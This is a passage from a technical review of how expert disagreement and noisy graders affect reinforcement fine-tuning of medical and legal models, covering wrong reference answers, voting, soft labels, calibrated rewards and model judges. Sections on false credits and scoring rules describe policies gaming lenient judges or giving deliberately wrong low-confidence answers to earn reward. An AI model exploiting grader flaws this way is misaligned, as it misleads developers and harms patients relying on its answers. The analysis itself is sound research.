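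Plesner and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after training with correct rewards and 60.3% after training with 30% of the groups inverted. They ran each setting only once and reported the best score from each run, so this is weak evidence that the noise was harmless.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found the greatest tolerance for wrong rewards, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test when the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. A 40% error rate means a J of 0.2, and two graders who erred independently at that rate would have a kappa of 0.04 in the balanced case. The very low starting score suggests that much of the gain may have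 come from learning to format answers as expected. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was higher, at 0.4.

Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a penalty for drifting from the starting model and left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. In a short test, restoring the limit recovered about six points. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee good results in practice, since the outcome also depends on the model and training settings.

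### Experiments with wrong reference answers

In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a problem could get the wrong reward in one pass and the right one in the next. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied reference answers that stayed wrong from pass to pass and found no safe amount of them.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on mathematics problems, with some or all of the reference answers replaced by the model's own mistakes. When all 12,769 answers were wrong, the model scored between 8.5 and 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than after training on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When 10% were wrong, the average drop was 1.5 points, and the drop grew with the share of wrong answers.

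The wrong answers did damage partly because they were mistakes the model already tended to make, so it earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct reference answers. A physician could make the same mistakes as a medical model if both learned from the same outdated textbook, or could approve a model's mistakes by checking its draft reference answers too quickly.

Zhu and Kang's other experiment is closer to a small expert project. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions that people translated into database queries. One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. They changed 372 of the 600 reference queries, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, for ten passes through either the original or the corrected set. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original set.

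The number of examples, the repeated passes and the human errors resemble those in a medical or legal project. But the error rate of 62% is far above the 20% that a kappa of 0.36 implies in the balanced case. The correctors and checkers also had only two conflicts to resolve, which suggests that most of the original queries contained mistakes that a careful colleague would recognise. The experiment therefore shows the harm that careless reference answers do, but it is weaker evidence about a contract question on which two careful lawyers disagree.

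Changing the training algorithm didn't solve the problem of wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO on mathematics questions, with half of the reference answers wrong. One alternative corrects the reward using a known error rate. None beat standard GRPO by more than two points on every test. The correction assumes that errors occur at random, but a wrong reference answer affects every attempt at the same question.

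Gupta and Joshi resolve the apparent conflict between these papers the same way, by distinguishing random flips from wrong answers based on the model's own errors, and that seems right. For a developer who has experts write one reference answer per case, Zhu and Kang's results are the better guide, although their title overstates the loss, which was 1.5 points at 10% noise.

### What *Spurious Rewards* shows

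*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the paper most often used to argue that reward quality hardly matters. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have a J of zero. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Training on wrong reference answers also produced large gains.

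Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's limit on update size favours the model's existing habits, which include working through problems in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had probably seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorised shortcuts, which training with the wrong rewards can activate.

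*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. It also found gains in other model families, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question still open. The effect isn't general, though. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on a 2025 mathematics competition. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic task.

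Zhu and Kang dispute the part of the study that used wrong reference answers. They found that at least 16.4% of those answers were correct, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the checking program didn't recognise an equivalent form. After they removed the correct ones, training with the remaining wrong answers improved the model no more than a reward for formatting did. This doesn't explain the gain from random rewards, though, because those don't depend on a reference answer.

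*Spurious Rewards* therefore shows that a rising test score doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything. It gives no reason to expect random rewards to teach a model to diagnose patients or advise clients. It also weakens some of the evidence that noise is harmless, since Lv and colleagues measured their result on MATH-500 with a related Qwen model. Rad and colleagues' experiment is more convincing because their random rewards raised the score by only 0.6 points. A developer training a medical model could do the same check with one short training run, using random rewards to see how much of the improvement remains.

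### How much agreement is enough

OpenAI's rule gives no minimum level of agreement, and none of these experiments establishes one. Despite their paper's title, Plesner and colleagues state that their results don't set a threshold for a grader's accuracy. Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell steadily as errors increased.

One study described by Gupta and Joshi comes closer to giving a cut-off. Model judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In the balanced case, 81% accuracy gives a J of 0.62, which should have been enough for learning. Training likely failed because the judges' errors weren't random, so the policy could learn to produce wrong answers that they marked as correct. Two experts who were each 81% accurate and made independent errors would have a kappa of about 0.38, close to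 the HealthBench figure, but this doesn't show that physicians with that level of agreement would also make a policy worse.

How much agreement a project needs depends on how the experts' judgements enter the reward. If their errors are independent and change from score to score, a kappa near 0.36 is probably enough for useful learning, though training would need roughly three times as many scored answers. If one expert writes 100 reference answers that the grader will use repeatedly, about 20 could be wrong at the same kappa, so the developer should have a second expert answer the cases before training. The set would be much safer at a kappa of 0.8, though we would still expect about five errors in the balanced case.

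Rad and colleagues advise developers to estimate J itself early in a project. In medicine, developers could collect the policy's answers to cases where a later scan or operation settled the diagnosis, then count how often the grader credits correct answers and how often it credits wrong ones. With 50 of each, an estimated J of 0.6 would have a margin of error of about 0.16. That is precise enough to show that the grader credits correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, but not to distinguish a J of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

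## Resolving disagreement or keeping it in the reward

A developer whose experts disagree can settle on one answer per case before training or build the disagreement into the reward. The best argument for settling is that a patient gets one treatment and a client gets one piece of advice. Much of the disagreement that researchers have traced also came from slips, missing facts and vague instructions, and a model gains nothing by learning those. The argument for keeping disagreement is that some of it reflects the limits of professional knowledge, and a policy that learns only the winning answer becomes more certain than the experts were.

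### Voting and weighted voting

Suppose three physicians independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

The error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%, so a set of 100 reference answers would contain about ten mistakes instead of 20. With five physicians it would contain about six.

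Nearly all of this improvement comes from the unanimous cases. The three physicians agree on 52% of cases, and only 1.5% of those shared answers are wrong. When they split two to one, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single physician, because two opposing votes cancel, leaving one. A developer should record which cases split and spend any extra effort on those.

Voting also needs enough voters and few enough options. Nearly every HealthBench case had only two graders, so any disagreement produced a tie. Three physicians who write open-ended diagnoses may name three different diseases, leaving no majority. A majority vote also can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

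A simple majority vote can be less accurate than the best expert in the group. If one physician is right 90% of the time and the other two 65%, the majority is right only 83% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the ideal weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the expert is right. The first physician's vote then gets a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 and the others get ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 each, so the first outvotes the other two combined.

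Developers rarely know these accuracies, but in 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them from the experts' votes. The procedure starts with the majority answer to each case and estimates each expert's error rates from how often they depart from it. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer in every case, re-estimates the rates from the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Because it tracks each type of mistake separately, it can allow for a physician who diagnoses pneumonia too readily. But it has no correct answers to check against, so a physician who is right when her colleagues are wrong will look unreliable, and her votes will count for less.

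*RE-PO* (2025) applies a similar scheme to training on preference comparisons. It estimates the reliability of each of the 227 people who compared answers in a public dataset. With Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on a chat test was 41.1%, against 36.7% when training weighted everyone equally. The gain might be smaller with physicians. Those in HealthBench hardly differed in leniency, and if they also hardly differed in accuracy, weighting their votes by reliability would change little.

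### Letting the experts talk

In adjudication, experts judge a case independently, then discuss it until they settle on one verdict. Practice varies even where developers have to prove that a product works. According to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, of 167 datasets for testing eye-imaging software, 17% had one grader per image, 26% had two, 25% had three or more, and the rest didn't specify. Some teams settled disagreements by discussion, some by majority vote and some by asking a senior clinician.

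*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared discussion with voting. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale, then discussed every image they had disagreed on. The discussion changed the majority grade of 113 images, 97 of them to a more severe grade. Of the 210 images graded moderate or worse after discussion, 25 (11.9%) had received a majority grade of mild or healthy. Individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26% of the 210.

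The same three specialists produced both sets of grades, so these numbers show that discussion changed their verdicts but not whether the new verdicts were right. Better evidence comes from a comparison with three other ophthalmologists who had also graded the images. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 cases in which their majority differed from the adjudicated grade. In 69 of them, the ophthalmologists had overlooked a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 39, the disagreement was over whether a mark was a lesion or a flaw in the image, such as dust on the lens. An expert who overlooked something can look again when a colleague points it out, which a vote doesn't allow.

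The specialists also drew the boundaries between grades differently at first, and resolved many of those disagreements by agreeing on narrower definitions. That made their grades more consistent, but they were choosing how to use the words "moderate" and "severe", and another panel could have chosen differently.

Adjudication is slow, so Krause and colleagues used it sparingly. They trained their model on about 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used 3,737 adjudicated images only to tune it. The model improved a lot over an earlier version, but they had also changed its design, the image resolution and the amount of training data, so it isn't clear how much adjudication contributed. Reserving adjudication for a small tuning set still makes sense for reinforcement fine-tuning. A developer who can adjudicate only 100 cases should probably start with the validation set, because a mistake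 there distorts every later comparison between models.

### Changing the question until experts agree

Developers can also change the question, as OpenAI recommends for tasks on which careful people often disagree. Adding a missing fact helps in cases like the ibuprofen question, which leaves out the name of the blood pressure pill.

But real users will still leave out the name of the pill. If every training prompt includes it, the policy gets no training in asking for it. The developer should keep some incomplete prompts and reward the policy for asking.

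Grading an answer on separate criteria can help when experts disagree about it as a whole. Two lawyers who disagree about whether a memo on the engineer's non-compete clause is good may still agree on whether it names the governing law and whether it warns that a court might narrow the clause. They will probably still disagree somewhat about how much each criterion should count, as the physicians did in the chest-pain example.

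A developer can go further and keep only the criteria that several experts endorse, as OpenAI did with HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. This excludes criteria that reflect one physician's personal preference, like the suggestion to make more phone calls, but physicians still disagree about how to apply the remaining criteria in more than a fifth of cases. Requiring consensus also favours general rules. Most physicians would agree that an answer should send a patient with an emergency to hospital, but few would independently think of the dose adjustment that one patient's kidney function requires.

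### Consensus among models

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) looks for consensus among language models instead. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately write 20 to 30 criteria for each of 5,166 mostly medical questions. A fourth model removes faulty criteria and groups those that mean the same thing. Only criteria that all three models proposed are kept, up to ten per question. Every question also gets two general criteria on accuracy and appropriateness.

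Zhu and colleagues used these rubrics to train a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. Their full method also subtracts credit for wrong statements, which ordinary yes-or-no scoring treats the same as omissions. When all eight answers to a question get the same score, a model judge compares them in pairs.

| Training criteria | HealthBench-Hard | Average of six medical tests | Following instructions |
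|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| From one model | 23.6–26.0 | 47.5–48.9 | 80.6–82.8 |
| From all three models | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| From all three, full method | 39.0 | 51.8 | 74.7 |

Consensus criteria clearly helped on HealthBench-Hard, where a model judge also scores answers against rubrics. They barely changed the average score across the six medical tests, and the model's ability to follow instructions dropped sharply, though the full method restored most of it. When Zhu and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, its HealthBench-Hard score rose from 9.5 to 33.2, but its scores fell slightly to moderately on three of the other five medical tests. Each comparison is based on a single training run.

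No panel of physicians chose the consensus criteria, so they don't represent expert consensus. Two medical experts later rated a sample of criteria without knowing which method had produced them. They considered 99% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86% to 87% of those from a single model. But the sample covered only 17 questions, and the experts didn't assess whether any criteria were missing.

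Three models trained on much of the same text may repeat the same outdated advice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three physicians who trained and practised separately. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share errors, and that requiring unanimity can discard a useful criterion that only one or two models proposed.

### What a developer loses by keeping only unanimous cases

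The simplest way to get agreement is to drop every case on which experts disagree. Suppose a hospital gives 1,000 case histories to three physicians, who all agree on 600 and disagree on 400. The developer discards the 400, trains on 500 of the 600 and validates on the other 100.

Before training, the model is right on 85% of the unanimous cases and, judging by what later tests showed about the patients, on 50% of the split ones. That is 71% of all cases. Training raises the validation score to 95%. What happens to the hospital depends on the cases that the developer threw away:

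| Accuracy on split cases after training | Validation score | Accuracy on all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50% | 95% | 77% |
| Falls to 30% | 95% | 69% |

In the second row, the model has become worse for the hospital while its validation score has risen by ten points. This could happen if training on clear cases taught the model to commit to the most obvious diagnosis. The validation score can't reveal the problem because the developer removed the split cases from the validation set too.

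A physician is most likely to want a second opinion on the cases where experts disagree. In the B-Path study of breast biopsies, a filter requiring two pathologists' diagnoses to match would have discarded more than half of the atypia readings but only about one in nine of the invasive cancers.

A developer who filters contested cases out of the training data can at least keep them in the validation set and report them separately. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend separating them from agreed cases because a model that has only learned to side with one group of physicians can otherwise look capable.

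Developers can also filter single answers instead of whole cases. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on medical questions with two model judges. If the judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than a set margin, the method replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in the group. The answer then has zero advantage, but the policy still learns from the rest of the group. This filter removed about 5% of answers and raised the HealthBench score to 34.7%, compared with 30.7% when the reward was the average of the two ratings. Training with the better judge alone gave 33.8%. The judges were models, so this is only indirect evidence about experts, but a developer could build a grader from each of two physicians' rubrics and filter answers the same way.

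### Eleven consultants, eleven models

A developer who chooses one expert's labels settles disagreements between experts in that expert's favour, perhaps without noticing. An experiment from intensive care shows the effect. For *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues asked 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital to grade the same 60 snapshots of patients from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), based on six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate conventional classifier, not a language model, on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another intensive care dataset.

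Agreement between pairs of models averaged a kappa of 0.255 and ranged from about zero to 0.48. The models agreed slightly better on patients who were about to die than on those about to leave intensive care alive. A hospital that adopted one of these models would have adopted one consultant's way of judging patients.

Some of the differences look like consistent styles of judgement. One consultant put 10% of the patients in grade E and 3% in the middle grade, C, while another put 2% in E and 37% in C. A separate model for each consultant could reproduce that consultant's grades fairly well, which suggests that both were following a rule, but the two models agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.27.

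A model trained on the majority grade of all 11 consultants was right on about 25% of the outside records, compared with 44% for one trained on the majority grade of only the consultants whose grades were easy for a model to learn. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that developers should check how easily a model can learn each expert's grades before combining them.

That goes further than the evidence allows. Every outside record came from a patient who either left intensive care alive or died within the hour, and only grades A and E counted as correct. A vote among 11 people probably favours the middle grades, which this test always marked wrong. With predictions averaged over five hours and looser cut-offs, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one. Learnable labels also follow a simple rule, which may not be a good one. Some of the disagreement between the models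 may also come from training on only 60 cases.

### Soft labels

Researchers who want to keep disagreement in the data sometimes call themselves perspectivists. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank argues that variation between people's labels isn't simply noise to remove. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) call for a "perspectivist turn", in which datasets keep individual judgements instead of reducing them to one.

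The simplest way to train on such data is with soft labels. Suppose ten physicians read a case, and six diagnose a pulmonary embolism, three pneumonia and one heart failure. A hard label would record only "pulmonary embolism", while a soft label gives the three diagnoses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Supervised training then pushes the model's probabilities toward the soft label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the soft label is a far better estimate of the true probabilities than any one expert's vote.

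When the same shares are used as a reward, however, reinforcement learning moves the policy toward the majority answer and drops the rest. If the reward for an answer is the share of physicians who gave it, a policy that copies the physicians' spread averages 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while one that always answers "pulmonary embolism" gets 0.60. With GRPO, if a group contains only embolism and pneumonia answers, rewards of 0.6 and 0.3 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

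The shares still have some use as rewards. Pneumonia earns more than a diagnosis that no physician considered, and the reward for an answer doesn't depend on whose opinion the developer happened to pick. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) uses several people's labels in the reward for the second reason, though its subject is recommendations, not medicine.

### Rewarding a calibrated spread

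To preserve the disagreement, the developer can have the policy state the probabilities in its answer and reward it for getting them right. This requires a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score to the true probabilities. A common choice is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Here, "what happened" is the diagnosis that a physician gave, and the grader averages over all ten:

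reward = 1 − average over physicians of the sum of (stated probability − 1 if that physician gave this diagnosis, otherwise 0)²

If the policy assigns a probability of 1 to an embolism, its loss is 0 for each of the six physicians who diagnose one and 1² + 1² = 2 for each of the other four. The average loss is 0.8, so the reward is 0.20. The table compares this answer with two others, on this case and on one where all ten physicians diagnose an embolism.

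| Stated probabilities (embolism, pneumonia, heart failure) | Physicians split 6–3–1 | Physicians unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The policy earns the most reward when it is certain only where the physicians agree. A blanket hedge earns 0.33 however the physicians vote. That is more than false certainty earns on the split case, but less than an accurate spread earns on either case.

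Published work has come close to this without using panels of experts. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the policy gives one answer and its confidence in it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. If the answer has probability p of being correct and the policy states p, the expected reward is p². A diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the policy should give the more likely diagnosis and state its actual confidence.

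*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a logarithmic score, which is also proper, could encourage a policy to give wrong answers with almost no confidence. For example, under the logarithmic rule, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. Under the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.36 on average and the wrong one still earns 0.

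Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the method to several answers at once. They trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 patient descriptions, each with a list of plausible diagnoses. The model names three diagnoses and gives a confidence for each. Its reward is one point for each named diagnosis that is on the list, minus the average squared error of the confidences. For a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, it gave tuberculosis a confidence of 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each.

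The three diagnoses included 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three attempts by a model trained to give a single answer with its confidence. But the first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, down from 55%. A physician deciding which tests to order might accept that trade, but a patient who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off. The lists came with the dataset rather than from a vote among physicians, so nobody has yet shown that a policy can learn in this way how expert opinion is divided.

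### Does training need a single answer?

Disagreement can be kept in the reward even though a training algorithm needs one number per answer, because that number can be calculated from several opinions. The order of the calculation matters. In the chest-pain example, one physician's weights gave answer B 0.55 and the other's gave it 0.40, while both gave answer A 0.50. Averaging the scores first gives B 0.475, just below A. In a group of two, GRPO then turns that small gap into advantages of +1 for A and −1 for B, as if both physicians had preferred A.

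The developer could instead compute the advantages under each physician's weights and average them. When the physicians rank two answers differently, each answer gets +1 from one physician and −1 from the other, so the average is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that comparison. It still learns as usual from pairs that both physicians rank the same way.

Averages are especially misleading when experts fall into camps. If half of the lawyers give a memo 8 and half give it 2, the average is 5, a score that none of them gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated human ratings of the same answer are often clustered or polarised, not scattered around a middle value. It trains a reward model to predict the whole distribution of ratings. *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives each answer an interval of possible rewards and compares the intervals, but these represent a model judge's uncertainty,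 not disagreement between experts.

A more serious worry is that the policy will learn to hedge on every case. The scoring rule prevents this only if the training set keeps plenty of unanimous cases, where hedging lowers the reward. The rule also counts physicians' careless errors as real disagreement. If each physician has a one in ten chance of making such an error, even an obvious case will look like a 90–10 split, and the policy will learn to express doubt that no attentive physician has.

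The shares must also be accurate, which takes many experts per case. With ten physicians, an observed share of 60% could easily reflect a true share anywhere from 30% to 90%. With two, the only possible shares are 0%, 50% and 100%. These errors partly average out over many cases, but *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning a model to predict the spread takes thousands of examples with repeated labels. Most medical and legal projects have far fewer such examples.

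### Guidelines, jurisdictions and juries

Naming the jurisdiction in the prompt settles some legal disagreements, and naming a guideline can do the same in medicine. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends mammograms every two years from age 40, while the National Health Service in England first invites women at about 50. Two physicians could give a 42-year-old opposite advice and both be following their guidelines. A developer can include the case twice, each time with a different guideline and its matching reference answer. The same can be done with the non-compete question, setting one version in California and the other in a state that enforces reasonable clauses.

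This method keeps both opinions while giving each prompt one right answer, so ordinary graders can score the responses. The policy must detect when the user hasn't named a country or state, which again means training on some incomplete prompts. The method needs no new algorithm, but no published experiment seems to have tested it in reinforcement fine-tuning for law or medicine.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, is for disagreements that depend on who is judging. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label an item. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system predicts its members' votes and combines them. As a grader, it could score a memo the way a jury of six employers' lawyers and six employees' lawyers would. The developer would have to state openly whose views count, whereas in a majority vote that depends on who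 happened to be on the panel.

The method needs differences between people that a model can learn. HealthBench has few of these. Physicians' specialties and leniency explain almost none of their disagreement, so a jury of cardiologists would probably vote much like a jury of family doctors. Lawyers who usually represent opposing sides may differ more predictably, but nobody has measured this.

### Matching the treatment to the disagreement

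Neither approach suits every disagreement, and a single project will usually contain several types.

| Why the experts differ | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone overlooked something | Vote, then discuss the split cases | A missed microaneurysm |
| The prompt lacks a fact | Add it, or reward asking for it | The unnamed blood pressure pill |
| The criterion is vague | Define it more narrowly or split it | Whether half a sentence counts as a warning |
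| They follow different rules | Name the rule in the prompt | Mammograms at 42 |
| The evidence doesn't settle the answer | Reward a calibrated spread | Embolism or pneumonia before a scan |
| They weigh values differently | Choose the panel openly, or skip comparisons on which it splits | How much to penalise false reassurance |

A calibrated spread suits questions of fact and prediction, such as a diagnosis or a client's chance of winning, but not a choice between actions. If half of the physicians would operate and half would wait, the policy has to recommend either surgery or waiting. A rubric can still reward it for including the disagreement and the reasons for it in its answer.

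Developers can't tell from kappa which of these disagreements they have, but they can find out by having the experts write down a reason for each verdict and then discuss a sample of the split cases, as the retina specialists did. If 30 of 50 splits are oversights, voting and discussion will resolve most of the disagreement. If the experts still disagree after an hour with the same facts and definitions, a single reference answer would record only the view that prevailed.

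## Model judges that stand in for experts

Experts don't have time to score every answer a policy writes during training, and a rubric adds to the work because each answer needs a verdict on every criterion. In the medical training runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Scale AI's study from May 2026, the policy went through 12,519 prompts five times and wrote 16 answers to each prompt each time, about a million answers in all. With about 26 criteria per rubric, the model judge gave roughly 26 million verdicts in a day and a half.

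Experts also take a long time to judge long professional documents. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), they needed over an hour on average to compare finished pieces of work.

Liu and colleagues found that changing the judge changed the trained policy even when the rubric stayed the same. Developers therefore have good reason to test several judges before training.

### Checking a judge against experts

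To test a model judge, developers usually have physicians grade a sample of answers on each criterion. The judge grades the same answers without seeing the physicians' grades, and the developers compare the two sets.

Percentage agreement can be misleading for model judges, as it can be when measuring agreement between physicians. HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a model judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with a physician almost as often as another physician did.

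Macro F1 is low for this kind of judge. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The judge that always returns "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only about 0.43.

OpenAI reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench. We can estimate a comparable figure for physicians from published rates. If two physicians each mark 77% of criteria as met and disagree on 22.5%, their F1 is 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", for a macro F1 of 0.68. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to match a physician about as well as another physician would.

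*MedHELM* compared ratings of medical answers by a jury of language models with ratings by clinicians. The intraclass correlation was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians.

The automated grader in *GDPval*, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so the grader achieved only about three-quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. It also agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, and they still recommend human experts.

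Scale AI tested its reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) against experts' verdicts on 100 medical and 100 science prompts. The three models had macro F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. Scale AI describes this as within the range of human agreement, but that range comes from HealthBench and PRBench, which used different answers and criteria.

In a separate test, each panel member matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. This measure differs from macro F1, but it suggests that the models agree with each other more than with experts. The models may share a reading of the criteria that differs from the physicians' reading, or the physicians may have made careless mistakes.

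### Seven candidate judges

Scale AI then compared cheaper judges with the panel's majority verdict. The judges graded answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written to 1,000 medical prompts before any reinforcement fine-tuning. A false credit is a criterion that the judge marked as met but the panel did not, and a false rejection is the reverse.

| Judge | Agreement with panel | False credits | False rejections | Estimated share of credits that are false |
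|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 56% |

The paper calls the two kinds of error "rates", but each row adds up to about 100%, so they are shares of all criteria. To calculate how often a judge credits an unmet criterion, we need to know how many criteria were unmet. The last column assumes the answers met 30% of the criteria, which is close to the share the paper reports for the untrained model in another analysis.

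On that assumption, GPT-4o-mini credited about 15% of the unmet criteria and rejected about 23% of the met ones, so its discrimination, J, was about 0.63. J was about 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These values depend on treating the panel as correct. Even the worst judge has a positive J, so if its errors were random, training would still move the policy in the right direction.

### Why false credits matter more

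Judges' errors usually aren't random, and GRPO reinforces whatever they credit. Suppose a criterion requires the policy to reduce a drug's dose for a patient with poor kidney function. If the judge rejects a correct dose because the answer states it awkwardly, the policy can recover the lost points by writing more clearly. But if the judge credits any mention of the kidneys, the policy can earn the points without working out the dose, and getting the dose right earns nothing extra.

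A policy can often learn to avoid false rejections, but the reward does not discourage false credits, and the policy may learn to produce more of them. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, even random false credits did more harm than random false rejections when J was 0.3, though both slowed learning.

Overall agreement alone isn't enough to choose a judge. GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B, but it gave about 50% more false credits. If those errors are easy to exploit, GPT-OSS-20B could be the better training judge.

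### Strict judges and lenient ones

Whether a judge seems lenient depends on whose verdicts it is compared with. GPT-5 gave slightly more credit than Scale AI's panel, but it seems strict compared with physicians. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts. The share of criteria that GPT-5 marked as met was nearly 19 percentage points lower than the physicians' share. Some larger open models were too lenient, crediting nearly all the criteria that physicians had marked as met but also many that they had marked as unmet.

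Two studies of Chinese medical answers also found that strong model judges gave less credit than physicians. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than either of two expert groups did. In *MedRealMM* (2026), physicians were more likely than the judges to award points for positive criteria.

Scale AI's panel may therefore be stricter than many physicians, and some of the false credits in the table may be verdicts that a physician would accept. We can't work out how many from these studies, because they used different answers and criteria. A developer could estimate the number by having physicians mark a sample of the criteria on which the judge and the panel disagree.

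### Judges on disputed criteria

Model judges differ most on criteria that are hard to apply. *RubricEval* (2026) collected such cases from tests of instruction following, not from medicine or law. Gupta and Joshi report that the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 55.65% to 84.81% on the harder half of the disputed items.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. Random guessing scores 50%. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the range corresponds to a J between 0.11 and 0.70. The weakest judge did little better than random guessing on these items.

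Adding more model judges has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. In *RubricEval*, when four judges agreed on a criterion, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the best single judge.

### Does agreeing like an expert make a judge an expert?

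The HealthBench and MedHELM results support the claim that, on average, model judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other. Developers often cite such agreement to defend a model judge, but it doesn't show that the judge is as good as an expert or safe to train against.

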